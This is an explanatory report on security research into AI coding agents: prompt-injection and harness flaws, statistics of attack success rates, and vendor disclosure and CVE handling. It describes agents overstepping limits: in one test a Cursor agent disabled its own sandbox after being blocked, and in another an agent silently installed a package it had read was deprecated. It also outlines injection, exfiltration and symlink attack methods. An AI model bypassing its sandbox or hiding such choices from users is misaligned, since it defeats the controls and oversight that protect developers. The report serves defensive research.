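Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs is a collection of demonstrations by one person. Windsurf appears in four post titles; Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer appear in three each; and Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor appear in one each. These counts partly reflect where he spent his time and how he divided his results into posts. Cost may also have limited his testing, since he spent $500 to test Devin, according to one title. A few posts cover products other than coding tools, such as ChatGPT.

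*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), the conference paper on the project, groups the attacks into a recurring sequence that it calls the "AI Kill Chain". It traces the attacks to shared design failures, including reliance on a model's output as a security control, weak isolation, and missing human approval. These failures recur at several competing companies, which supports that diagnosis. However, a researcher who uses the same techniques on every product will tend to find the same weaknesses and may miss those that require another approach.

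IDEsaster makes the most impressive headline claim. Marzouk says that broadly applicable attacks affected every tool he tested. The Hacker News calls the products popular but doesn't explain how he chose them, whether he excluded any, or how many attempts he made. Readers therefore can't tell whether "every tool" covers most of the market or only the tools he expected to be vulnerable.

The meaning of "affected" also varied between vendors. For the same group of attacks, Cursor and Roo Code received CVEs, while Anthropic responded with a security warning in Claude Code. The Hacker News lists ten CVEs for its three examples because the same mistake received a separate CVE in each product. The total of 24 therefore counts each mistake once per product, so there must be fewer than 24 distinct mistakes. The main finding, that many vendors had overlooked the same danger, still holds.

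*Takedown* gives the fullest account of its method. Lee and colleagues intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, tried prompts from two existing test collections and some of their own, and studied the agents' code. Two products ran partly on the vendor's servers, and the researchers could only observe how those parts behaved. Half of the agents were extensions for Microsoft's VS Code editor, and the rest were separate applications. Under default settings, the team ran commands of their choice in five agents, and in four they could take files from anywhere on the machine. In one of the five, a model decided by default whether a command needed approval, and the team's command ran without the user being asked.

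The paper describes these attacks as needing no user interaction or approval, but that is true only once the malicious text has reached the agent. In its worked examples, the user first fetches a web page or a list of reported problems, or gives the agent a task. One example starts with a web tool that, according to another part of the paper, always asks for approval. The result is still serious, because fetching a page is an ordinary request.

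The disclosure figures are inconsistent. The researchers describe two of the fifteen issues as duplicates in the text, meaning that someone else had already reported them, but mark three as duplicates in the list of issues. Two others had led to fixes with CVEs, and the remaining ten had the status "reported". Because the researchers withheld product names and version numbers while disclosure continued, outsiders can't repeat the tests from the paper or connect the results to a particular tool. The researchers also give no success rates for the complete attacks.

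At least one flaw, CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, appears both in Rehberger's list and among Marzouk's examples. One of the KAIST duplicates was a leak through diagrams, the same kind of leak that Rehberger published for Cursor. Adding the three totals would therefore count some flaws twice. But the overlap makes the findings more credible, because several people found the same weaknesses separately. It also suggests that these weaknesses were not hard to find.

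### The same mistakes in newer features

In autumn 2026, two security companies published flaws that each affected several products. Plugin4Shell, published by AIR, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). The flaw concerns plugins, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version by recording that version's unique identifier. The agents used Git, the version-control program, to request the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it, so under some conditions whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code.

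Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could arrive without any action by the user. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* stresses that the fault is not in the AI model. The flaw resembles the faulty command checks, because the harness relied on another program to interpret a piece of text as intended and didn't verify the result.

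AIR says that anyone who runs a major coding agent and installs marketplace plugins is exposed. But according to its own technical explanation, the attack works on three of the agents only if the service hosting the plugin's code allows branches (parallel versions of a project) whose names look like version identifiers. GitHub forbids such names, while Bitbucket and privately run servers allow them. GitHub cited its rule in reply, and AIR objected that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Help Net Security doesn't report how many plugins those other services host, so its coverage doesn't show how much the disagreement matters.

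Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. AIR has a commercial interest in describing everyone else as exposed, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and announced that customers who used them were unaffected.

Forever Security's EMBRACE research examined the web browsers built into AI coding tools. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) explains three rules that ordinary browsers enforce. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Vendors had loosened their built-in browsers so that agents could preview projects and read pages. In each of the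 five products, the built-in browser no longer enforced one of these rules.

In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local page could read files across the disk after the developer clicked a link to it in the assistant's reply. Codex did not confine the page to its project folder. VS Code and Claude Desktop had a check to do so, but it didn't cover background scripts that the page could start. In Forever's demonstration, the page collected login keys and access tokens. On 29 October, Codex and VS Code still had no fix. Anthropic and Microsoft had declined Forever's reports because the user had trusted the project folder.

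Copilot's flaw was a misleading address display. A web page could set the address the app showed, and the app checked only that the text looked like a web address. Forever's researchers displayed GitHub's sign-in address above a fake form, and the agent's own list of open tabs showed the same address. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.29 on 13 October.

These findings fit the kinds of flaw that researchers had described in 2025. The setting was also familiar, since Constantin (2025) had reported an attack on Cursor's browser the previous November in *Rogue MCP servers can take over Cursor's built-in browser*. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), Trail of Bits researchers also found that browsers with built-in AI agents had weaknesses that web developers had spent years learning to prevent. As vendors have added features such as plugin updates and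 built-in browsers, the mistakes have spread to those features.

It is unclear whether the older kinds of flaw have become rarer. Vendors have fixed many of the individual flaws from 2025, but none of these studies repeats the earlier tests on 2026 versions. Researchers may also have moved to new features because those are easier to break or more likely to attract attention, so what they publish could shift even if the old weaknesses remained.

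One result from Forever's test of Cursor doesn't fit the classification well. A web page showed a harmless-looking button with a command for the agent hidden behind it, and the developer pressed one key to approve the agent's request to run the command. Cursor's sandbox stopped it. The agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again, which the model decided to do without any instruction from the page.

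Cursor shipped a fix on 1 October. Letting an agent turn off its own sandbox is a design choice that a vendor can reverse. The model's persistence is harder to fix, and Forever's Gal Weizman says his team has seen the same behavior from agents in other research. Help Net Security reports that the attack on Cursor depends on the model and doesn't work every time, but gives no success rate.

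## Showing that an attack works, and how often

One clean demonstration is enough to prove that an attack can happen, but showing how often it happens takes repeated runs of a defined set of attacks. Forever's attack on Cursor was reported without a success rate, so it supports only the claim that the attack can happen.

The proof a finding needs also depends on whether the flaw lies in ordinary code or in the model's choices. In the Claude Code flaw that exposed API keys, the same project file triggers the same requests each time, so a tester learns little by repeating a successful test. Some flaws in ordinary code are less regular, such as those that depend on which of two programs finishes first. When a flaw depends on the model's choices, measuring how often an attack works always takes repeated runs.

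If an attack needs both a deceived model and a faulty harness, a tester can check the harness separately by directly giving it the action a deceived model would propose. If the harness fails, the vendor has a bug to fix, even if the attack rarely deceives the model.

Showing that a product is safe takes more evidence than showing that it is vulnerable. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tried four attacks on seven AI tools, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. They hid instructions in the description of an add-on tool, sent an ordinary request such as adding two numbers, and graded the outcome as safe, partial or unsafe. One run can justify an "unsafe" grade. Some protection came from fixed properties of the software, such as the text-only display of command-line tools, which makes links harder to disguise. In the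 file-reading test, however, Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue were safe because the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused. The published procedure does not include repeating a test, and a single refusal does not rule out an attack that works up to 95% of the time.

### What a sound demonstration contains

The payload, the part of an attack that would do the damage, should be harmless in a demonstration. Check Point's researchers used one that opened Calculator. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would run a hostile script from a shared repository. They ran the agents in isolated containers, planted a fake secret in each, and set up a stand-in for the attacker's server. They counted an attack as successful only if that server received the secret. This put no real data at risk, and the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account of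 what it had done.

*CARI* (2026), another study of attacks on coding agents, uses a similarly strict rule. An attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the harmful action, not if it just describes the action or prints the command. Under a looser rule, an attack might count as successful even if the agent quoted the malicious command to warn the user about it. When an attack has several stages, such as reading a password and then sending it out, the researchers record each stage, but their main measure counts only complete attacks.

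Researchers can use full logs to work out why an attempt succeeded or failed. When Zhu and colleagues asked agents to run a project's tests, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of runs. The agent opened the poisoned file in 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. By these figures, about one success in six came in a run where the agent never opened the file, presumably because running the tests executed it anyway. In those runs, a model that was better at recognising hostile code would have helped only if it had also read the file first. The study also found that agents given security rules issued warnings more often, but the rules did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warnings came too late.

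A comparison run without the attack shows whether the attack caused the result. In Forever's test, the agent switched off Cursor's sandbox although the web page hadn't told it to. A run in which the sandbox blocked a harmless command would show whether the agent also switches it off when nobody is attacking. One comparison run is too few if the behaviour varies. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of hidden instructions in industrial documents, includes 3,000 runs with an attack, of which 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded, and 150 runs without one. If none of 150 comparison runs produces the harmful result, its rate without an attack is probably below 2%.

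Researchers should also publish their failed runs, sorted by cause. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models each tried 100 times to break into the same deliberately vulnerable server. Claude Sonnet 4 fully succeeded in 61 runs, and an overload at Anthropic cut the other 39 short. Its success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. The method in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) excludes runs that failed because of problems with the test setup, such as a crashed sandbox or exhausted credit. This is reasonable, but longer runs are more likely to hit an outage because they make more calls, so the remaining runs may not be typical. Publishing both rates lets readers decide how to treat the interrupted runs.

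A report on an attack should count abandoned versions among the failures. A researcher who tries forty wordings and publishes the one that worked has shown that the attack can work. To estimate how often that wording works, the researcher needs new runs, because the wording was chosen for its success in the earlier one.

### How much to publish

To repeat a test, other people need its exact conditions and the attack itself. But anyone can then use the published attack.

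Zhu and colleagues released their payloads and code. They argue that the techniques were already public and that their contribution is the measurement. Huang and colleagues published their logs and an example of their hostile test server. The KAIST team withheld even the product names while vendors worked on fixes.

When a flaw is in ordinary code, researchers can wait for a fix before publishing the details, which then endanger only people who haven't installed it. A flaw in a model's behaviour may have no complete fix, and text that misleads one model may also work on its successor or on a competitor's product. One compromise is to publish the versions, settings, definition of success and full counts of attempts and successes, but give the exact text only to the vendor and a few researchers who agree to repeat the test. The public must then trust those researchers, which is less reliable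 than an open test but better than trusting the original author alone. If a technique is already widely known, withholding it protects hardly anyone, so full publication makes more sense.

### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve combinations of model, harness and settings. Each combination attempted a standard set of 500 programming tasks ten times, for 60,000 runs in total. Although nothing about a combination changed between repetitions, its score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

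The differences remained when the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. The computers that run a model introduce tiny numerical variations. These can change a word early in a run, which can lead the agent to a different solution. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports similar variation in attack tests, where some prompts succeeded in only some of their 49 repeats under settings that should always have produced the same output.

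Scores on single tasks vary much more between runs than an average over 500 tasks does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run but by only 0.0035 over repeated runs, a lead too small to distinguish from zero. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) covers 432 configurations with five runs each and attributes about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs with identical setups.

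The results of small attack tests also vary a great deal from run to run. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports six tests of attempts to deceive agents, each run three times. The standard deviation of the success rate, a measure of its typical distance from the average, averaged 7.1 percentage points and reached 11.5. The percentages look like they come from sets of only six to ten cases, where one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points or more.

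### What a handful of runs can show

A confidence interval turns a count into a range of plausible true success rates. If an attack succeeds in three of five runs, the exact 95% interval is about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the blogger Crosley reports on attacks that Rehberger published in August 2026 against Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. By Crosley's account, one attack succeeded in three of five runs, and another succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second. Rehberger warned that the samples were small. These results show that the attacks can work, but five runs are too few to tell whether an attack works one time in five or nearly always.

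| Result | Plausible true rate (95% confidence) |
| :--- | :--- |
| 3 successes in 5 runs | About 15% to 95% |
| 4 successes in 5 runs | About 28% to 99% |
| 9 successes in 15 runs | About 32% to 84% |
| 0 successes in 720 independent runs | Below about 0.4% |
| 0 successes in 72 independent scenarios | Below about 4% |

*CARI* normally uses 15 trials for each attack and model, which still leaves a wide range of plausible success rates. A tester needs roughly 100 runs to measure a rate near 60% to within ten points either way.

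OpenAI's bug bounty for AI-specific flaws requires a reported prompt injection to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Five runs are too few to tell reliably whether an attack meets this standard, since one that works 40% of the time would still succeed three or more times in about a third of such tests. The threshold presumably makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor guide to danger, because an attack that works 10% of the time will more likely than not succeed at least once in seven independent attempts.

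A count of zero also does not rule out a low success rate. If none of N independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode, which would put the rate below about 0.4%. That bound is one-sided, and a two-sided interval, like those for the five-run results, would reach about 0.5%.

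### When repeated runs agree

The 0.4% bound assumes that the 720 attempts were independent, and they probably weren't. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a scenario that deceives a model once is likely to do so again. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes evaluation as sampling at two levels, first a task from all possible tasks and then one run of that task. A tester who runs a scenario ten times learns a lot about that scenario but little about the others.

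In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five tries and fewer than 1% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, because some tasks were much easier for it than others.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

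ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Here σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. An ICC of 0 means that runs of the same task agree no more than runs of different tasks, and an ICC of 1 means that they always agree. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the researchers found values from 0.30 to 0.77. A standard statistical formula converts n tasks with T runs each into an equivalent number of independent attempts:

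nT / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

With GAIA's values, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 90 to 190 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise to between 1.5% and 3.3%. If all runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 72 independent results, and the bound would be about 4%. Nobody can estimate the ICC of these attacks from the zero result, because all 720 outcomes were the same. The 4% bound is the safest to quote because it holds however strongly the runs are correlated, provided the scenarios are independent.

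Clustering also affects how to interpret rates above zero. In the same evaluation, the 5.83% success rate against another product represents 42 successes in 720 attempts. Those successes could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from only five that worked in most of their runs. In the second case, an attacker who found one of the five would have a fairly dependable attack.

The intervals that Zhu and colleagues report are probably too narrow for the same reason. Their main experiment was 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4, with permission to act freely. The attack succeeded in 8.6% of runs when the agent fixed a bug and in 45.5% when it ran tests. The published interval for running tests, 41.1% to 50.0%, treats about 480 runs as independent, although they all come from 20 repositories. If runs in the same repository agreed only as much as GAIA's lowest value, those 480 runs would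 give about as much information as 60 independent ones, and the interval would be roughly 33% to 58%. The difference between the two tasks is large enough to remain after this correction, but the rate for repositories in general is much less certain than the published interval suggests.

With a fixed budget, testers learn more about a product from many different attacks than from many repeats of a few. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average success rate as σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where n is the number of tasks, T is the number of runs per task, σ_b² is the variance between tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, adding tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In their example with 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with forty runs each. But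 to learn how reliable one particular attack is, a tester has to repeat it.

More repeats and better statistics can't extend a result to attacks unlike those tested. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports success rates of 66.9% to 84.1% for 314 attack texts in Cursor, depending on the development project. A different set of texts could have produced very different rates. Likewise, the 4% bound applies only to attacks like those in the 72 scenarios. An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that work rather than picking at random from a fixed list, and an attack that works in most runs can exist even when the success rate over such a list is close to zero.

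### Why small rates matter

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 63%. At 0.4%, the highest rate compatible with 720 independent failures, it is about 98%.

Attackers can realistically make large numbers of attempts. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Even if only one in 10,000 independent attempts worked, 250,000 attempts would produce about 25 successes.

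Repeating an attack helps an attacker less when the same attack tends to have the same result each time. Suppose one attack text in 1,000 always works and the others never do. An attacker who picks a text at random and tries it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of success, while one who tries 1,000 different texts has about a 63% chance.

NIST advises that testing an attack several times may give more realistic results. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, the average success rate in the US AI Safety Institute's tests rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated their attacks. If each try of every attack had an independent 57% chance of success, two tries would have raised the rate to 82%, and a few more would have brought it close to 100%. The smaller increase suggests that some attacks hardly ever worked, even when repeated.

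## Reporting a flaw, and what the vendor's answer proves

A vendor that receives a report decides separately whether the behaviour is real, whether it breaks a promise the vendor has made about the product, whether to change the product, and whether the flaw needs a public identifier. Outsiders usually learn the result of only one or two of these decisions. They can therefore mistake a fix for full agreement with the researcher, or a refusal to fix for a denial that the behaviour occurred.

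### From submission to publication

Rehberger's report that Claude Code could leak data through DNS lookups was handled smoothly. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, he told Anthropic about the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested requiring approval for four network commands. Anthropic soon rated the flaw 7.1 and reported it fixed on 6 June. He published in August, by which time automatic updates should have reached most users.

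A researcher sends the report to the vendor's security email address or through a bounty platform such as HackerOne, which handles reports for many companies. Staff at the vendor or the platform triage the report, checking whether it is complete, new and plausible. Someone should then reproduce the flaw by following the researcher's steps on another machine. The vendor also checks whether the flaw is within its scope, the written list of products and kinds of flaw that it accepts. If the vendor accepts the report, its engineers write a fix, an authorised organisation assigns a CVE, and the vendor and researcher agree on when to publish.

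The steps don't always come in that order. A triager can judge scope from the description alone, so a refusal doesn't mean that anyone tried the attack. Anthropic closed Wiz's report about misleading approval prompts within about a day. Its answer disputed who was responsible but didn't dispute the observed behaviour. The report got the label "Informative", which bounty platforms use for reports that contain useful information but call for no immediate action.

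When a vendor rejects a report, the researcher should ask whether anyone reproduced the behaviour, on which version, and which rule excludes it. If the vendor answers, readers can tell whether the two sides disagree about the facts or the policy.

### Who assigns a CVE

The CVE Program delegates the numbering to several hundred organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Each has an agreed scope, and a vendor that is a CNA normally decides first whether to number a flaw in its own products. Organisations called Roots appoint CNAs and settle disputes over scope. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, is now a Root and appointed a new CNA on 1 July 2026, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

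Under its policy for numbering flaws in its own products, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It will generally assign a CVE number if the flaw is exploitable, important and in software that OpenAI distributes. A flaw on OpenAI's servers generally gets no number, because customers have nothing to install. OpenAI also assigns none for misconfigurations or for defence-in-depth fixes, which strengthen a product without repairing a specific vulnerability. The policy does not cover model behaviour such as jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to break its rules.

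Codex could therefore have a serious weakness in its model or on OpenAI's servers that never appears in a CVE count. The policy also excludes flaws that OpenAI finds through its normal internal security work.

If a vendor isn't a CNA, it can publish an advisory on GitHub and ask GitHub for a CVE number, which is how the Cursor flaw from the Wiz study got its number. Some security companies are also CNAs. Cato Networks' *Product Vulnerability Report* lists the company's scope as its own products and third-party products that no other CNA covers, so Cato could sometimes assign a number to a flaw that its own researchers found. Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). If that is right, Anthropic now makes the first decision on whether a flaw in Claude Code gets a CVE number, and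 a researcher who disagrees can take the dispute to a Root.

A CVE number may also come with little outside checking. NVD's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026), Cursor's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists GitHub as its source. NIST, which runs the database, states there that it does not necessarily agree with the facts on the pages it links to.

Even the severity scores depend on small judgements. GitHub rated that flaw 9.3, or "critical". Using the same version of the scale, the security company VulnCheck gave 8.7, or "high", to a second flaw in Cursor, in which the program ran a file planted in a project folder. The scores differ only because of the entry for user interaction. GitHub entered "none", although the user has to make a harmless request to the agent, while VulnCheck counted opening the folder as "passive" interaction.

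### GhostApproval and its six answers

Between 12 February and 5 March 2026, Wiz told six vendors that their agents would write through a symbolic link to a file outside the project.

| Product | Severity according to Wiz | CVE | Versions Wiz lists | Status on 8 July 2026 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Amazon Q Developer | High | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server before 1.69.0 | Fixed in 1.69.0 |
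| Google Antigravity | Critical | Under assessment | 1.19.6 | Fixed |
| Cursor | Critical | CVE-2026-50549 | Before 3.0 | Fixed in 3.0 |
| Augment | Critical | None | 0.754.3 | No fix |
| Windsurf | Critical | None | 1.9566 | No fix |
| Claude Code | Disputed | None | 2.1.42 | Rejected |

The products failed in different ways. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked the user before writing, but the prompt showed the link's name instead of the file it led to. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote first and then offered to undo the change. Augment never asked, and it would also read a file outside the project and show its contents in the chat.

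Anthropic's defence, that the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit, can apply only to products that asked the user first. The useful comparison is therefore among Google, Cursor and Anthropic. Google and Cursor changed their products, while Anthropic declined the report. Wiz writes that "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but only three of the six did. Even a majority couldn't settle whether the behaviour is a vulnerability, since each vendor decides what it promises about its own product.

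Wiz's better argument is that the user's consent wasn't informed. In its test of Claude Code, the model's visible reasoning identified the real target as a sensitive settings file, but the prompt mentioned only an edit to `project_settings.json`. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty". The user approved a different action from the one that followed. Anthropic's reply about the trusted folder doesn't fully answer this objection, because a person can trust a folder and still rely on the next prompt to name the right file. But Anthropic can reasonably say that no prompt protects someone who has vouched for a hostile project, since such a project can do harm in many other ways.

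The argument about timing is harder to resolve. Wiz noticed warnings about such links in Claude Code 2.1.173 and later versions, and at first wrote that Anthropic had declined to say whether Wiz's report had prompted the change. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its triage system. It added that the warning had shipped after an internal review, in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report.

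But Wiz lists Claude Code version 2.1.42, which is higher than 2.1.32 and should have included the warning. Perhaps the early warning didn't cover the case Wiz tried, or perhaps Wiz recorded a different version from the one in its screenshots. Wiz added Anthropic's reply to its write-up without explaining the conflict. Anyone who can still install both versions could settle the question by running the same harmless demonstration in each.

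Anthropic does treat some link flaws as vulnerabilities. Vulners' *Claude Code* reproduces an advisory about commands in Claude Code's sandbox that could create links leading outside the workspace, which the unsandboxed part of the program then followed. The sandbox was supposed to confine those commands whether or not the user trusted the folder. By refusing Wiz's report, Anthropic limited what it promises after a user has approved an edit, but the refusal is not evidence that the approval prompt was accurate.

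Amazon gave the most informative answer of the six. It credited Wiz, named the repaired version, published a bulletin and assigned a CVE, so there is little doubt that the flaw existed. Google's fix also supports Wiz's account, although in July Google was still deciding whether to assign a CVE. Augment acknowledged the report within two weeks and promised an update. The maker of Windsurf took from 2 March to 23 June to acknowledge it. An acknowledgement shows only that the report arrived, so in July the public evidence for these two products was Wiz's own demonstration. Press coverage added little, because articles such as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* relied on Wiz for the technical claims.

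### One CVE, two discoverers

Cursor's answer to Wiz involves a second team, at Cato Networks. Cato had reported two flaws, described in *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), to Cursor on 19 February, eight days before Wiz's report. Cursor rejected both reports on 23 February because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. On 26 February, Cato went directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Cursor shipped fixes for both flaws in Cursor 3.0 on 2 April.

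The behaviour was the same on 23 February as on 26 February, so the first refusal was evidence of how one reader had applied the policy. Cato's experience also suggests that getting the report to engineers who can judge its consequences is a sensible first step for anyone contesting a refusal.

Cato and Wiz both cite CVE-2026-50549, and neither write-up mentions the other team. This looks like independent rediscovery, but their descriptions of the flaw differ. In Wiz's account, the repository already contains a symbolic link, and the user clicks Accept on a misleading display. In Cato's, the misled agent creates the link, and when Cursor's check of the file's real location fails, the write goes ahead without approval. The official record, the CVE Program's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), closely follows Cato's version and credits no finder.

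The safest conclusion is that two teams separately found that Cursor could write through a link to a file outside the project. They may have found the same error in different ways, or two related errors that Cursor fixed in the same release. The KAIST study had reported mishandled links in most of the agents it examined, so a third team has also found evidence of the general weakness.

The dates also need checking. According to Wiz's timeline, Cursor published the CVE and released the fix on 5 June. But the CVE record shows that GitHub reserved the number on 4 June and published the entry on 25 June, and Cato says the fixed version came out on 2 April. Anyone relying on Wiz's date would think Cursor took about 14 weeks to fix the flaw, when it took about five.

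### Contesting a refusal in public

The security company Mindgard reported the planted-file flaw with a score of 8.7, and the reporting process went much less smoothly. Cursor for Windows looked for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If a malicious project contained a program with Git's name, Cursor ran it as soon as someone opened the folder.

According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, the company emailed Cursor on 15 December 2025 and got no answer until 15 January, when Cursor's head of security said an automated invitation to its private bounty programme had failed. Mindgard resubmitted the report through HackerOne, which closed it a day later as informative and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report the same day and reproduced the flaw. Mindgard then asked repeatedly for an update, got no substantive answer from Cursor, and published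 the details on 14 July.

Cursor's eventual statement, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, confirms much of this story. In it, Cursor admits that it was slow to answer the researchers, but says the report was out of scope because customers are responsible for the repositories they open. Cursor gave The Stack the same explanation for its article *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*. The statement points customers to Workspace Trust, a setting that prevents untrusted folders from running code "when enabled", whereas Anthropic's argument about Wiz's report at least relied on a trust question that every user sees.

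In August, Cursor updated the statement, saying that the program no longer looked for Git in the open folder and advising users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor had changed the code without withdrawing its view that the report was out of scope. The company can also act quickly when it accepts a report. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) credits it with patching, within two days, a flaw that another team found.

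Mindgard's account presents the flaw as still unfixed at publication, but its last documented check was on 30 April, with version 3.2.16. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer pointed to press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson dated the fix to 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. Nobody outside Cursor can easily tell whether the newest version was still vulnerable when Mindgard published. Researchers can avoid this problem by repeating the demonstration on the current version just before they publish.

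The customer asked because their security team had suspended use of Cursor and they couldn't find an official advisory that named a fixed version. Their test on a recent build suggested that Cursor no longer ran the planted program, even with Workspace Trust off. Cursor staff later confirmed in the same thread that the code had changed.

The CVE Program's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) shows that VulnCheck, a company with no part in the dispute, reserved a CVE for the flaw the day after Mindgard's post and published the record two days later. So a vendor's refusal doesn't always prevent a CVE. The record cites Mindgard's post as its technical source, and nothing in it suggests that VulnCheck repeated the test. It lists only version 3.2.16 as affected, so a company that checks its software against the record could wrongly conclude that every other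 version is safe.

### Fixes that need retesting

The Black Hat 2026 talk about agents in three vendors' own repositories came from the security company Novee. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches during disclosure before it assigned CVE-2026-54316. Adversa AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, counts three released patches that the attack got past.

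If Novee had stopped after the first patch, Anthropic could have announced a fix in good faith and users would have installed a version that was still vulnerable. The "fixed in" number in an advisory is the vendor's claim until someone retests it. A good retest repeats the original demonstration on the patched version, tries close variations, and checks that the agent can still do the harmless part of the task. Without that last check, the tester can't tell whether the attack failed because the flaw was fixed or because the whole feature stopped working.

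A single CVE may also cover only part of a chain of flaws. An advisory that GitLab reproduces credits Novee with reporting a covert way to send data out of Claude Code, but the conference demonstration ended with the attacker running commands and stealing credentials. Readers have to match each step to an advisory to find out whether a vendor has fixed the whole chain.

Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when it runs unattended, even though the change could break customers' workflows. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented that agents should treat a shared instruction file as untrusted. That protects OpenAI's repository, but customers with similar workflows have to read the documentation and make the change themselves. Underhill's summary describes all three responses as mitigations, but only Google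 and Anthropic changed the product that customers run.

### A report that nobody will act on

Glow Labs, a security research group, reported flaws that no one is actively responsible for fixing. It studied transcripts of coding sessions in which an agent suggested or installed an outdated MCP server, and found agents choosing abandoned packages over maintained ones. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of these sessions, the agent apparently supplied the package's name from its training data. Glow Labs selected only sessions involving an outdated server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents suggest or install one in general.

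The group found four high-severity flaws in the abandoned servers, one of which could let a misled agent run any command. The report was closed as out of scope. The maintainers said they had archived the code in May 2025 and would not fix it, but would consider marking one package as deprecated so that users get a warning. In one session, an agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

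The vendor's refusal is accurate about who maintains the code, but that has no bearing on whether the flaws are real or whether people are exposed to them. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025. Automated systems can download the same package many times, so the number of affected people is unknown and presumably far smaller.

The flaws also had no CVEs, so scanners that look for known vulnerabilities would miss them. The age of the code doesn't explain this, because the CVE Program has a tag for products that were already unsupported when a flaw got its CVE number. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow Labs would like the makers of coding agents to refuse or flag deprecated servers, but points out that this protects everyone only if all of them do it. Each maker can also correctly say that the flaw is in somebody else's package.

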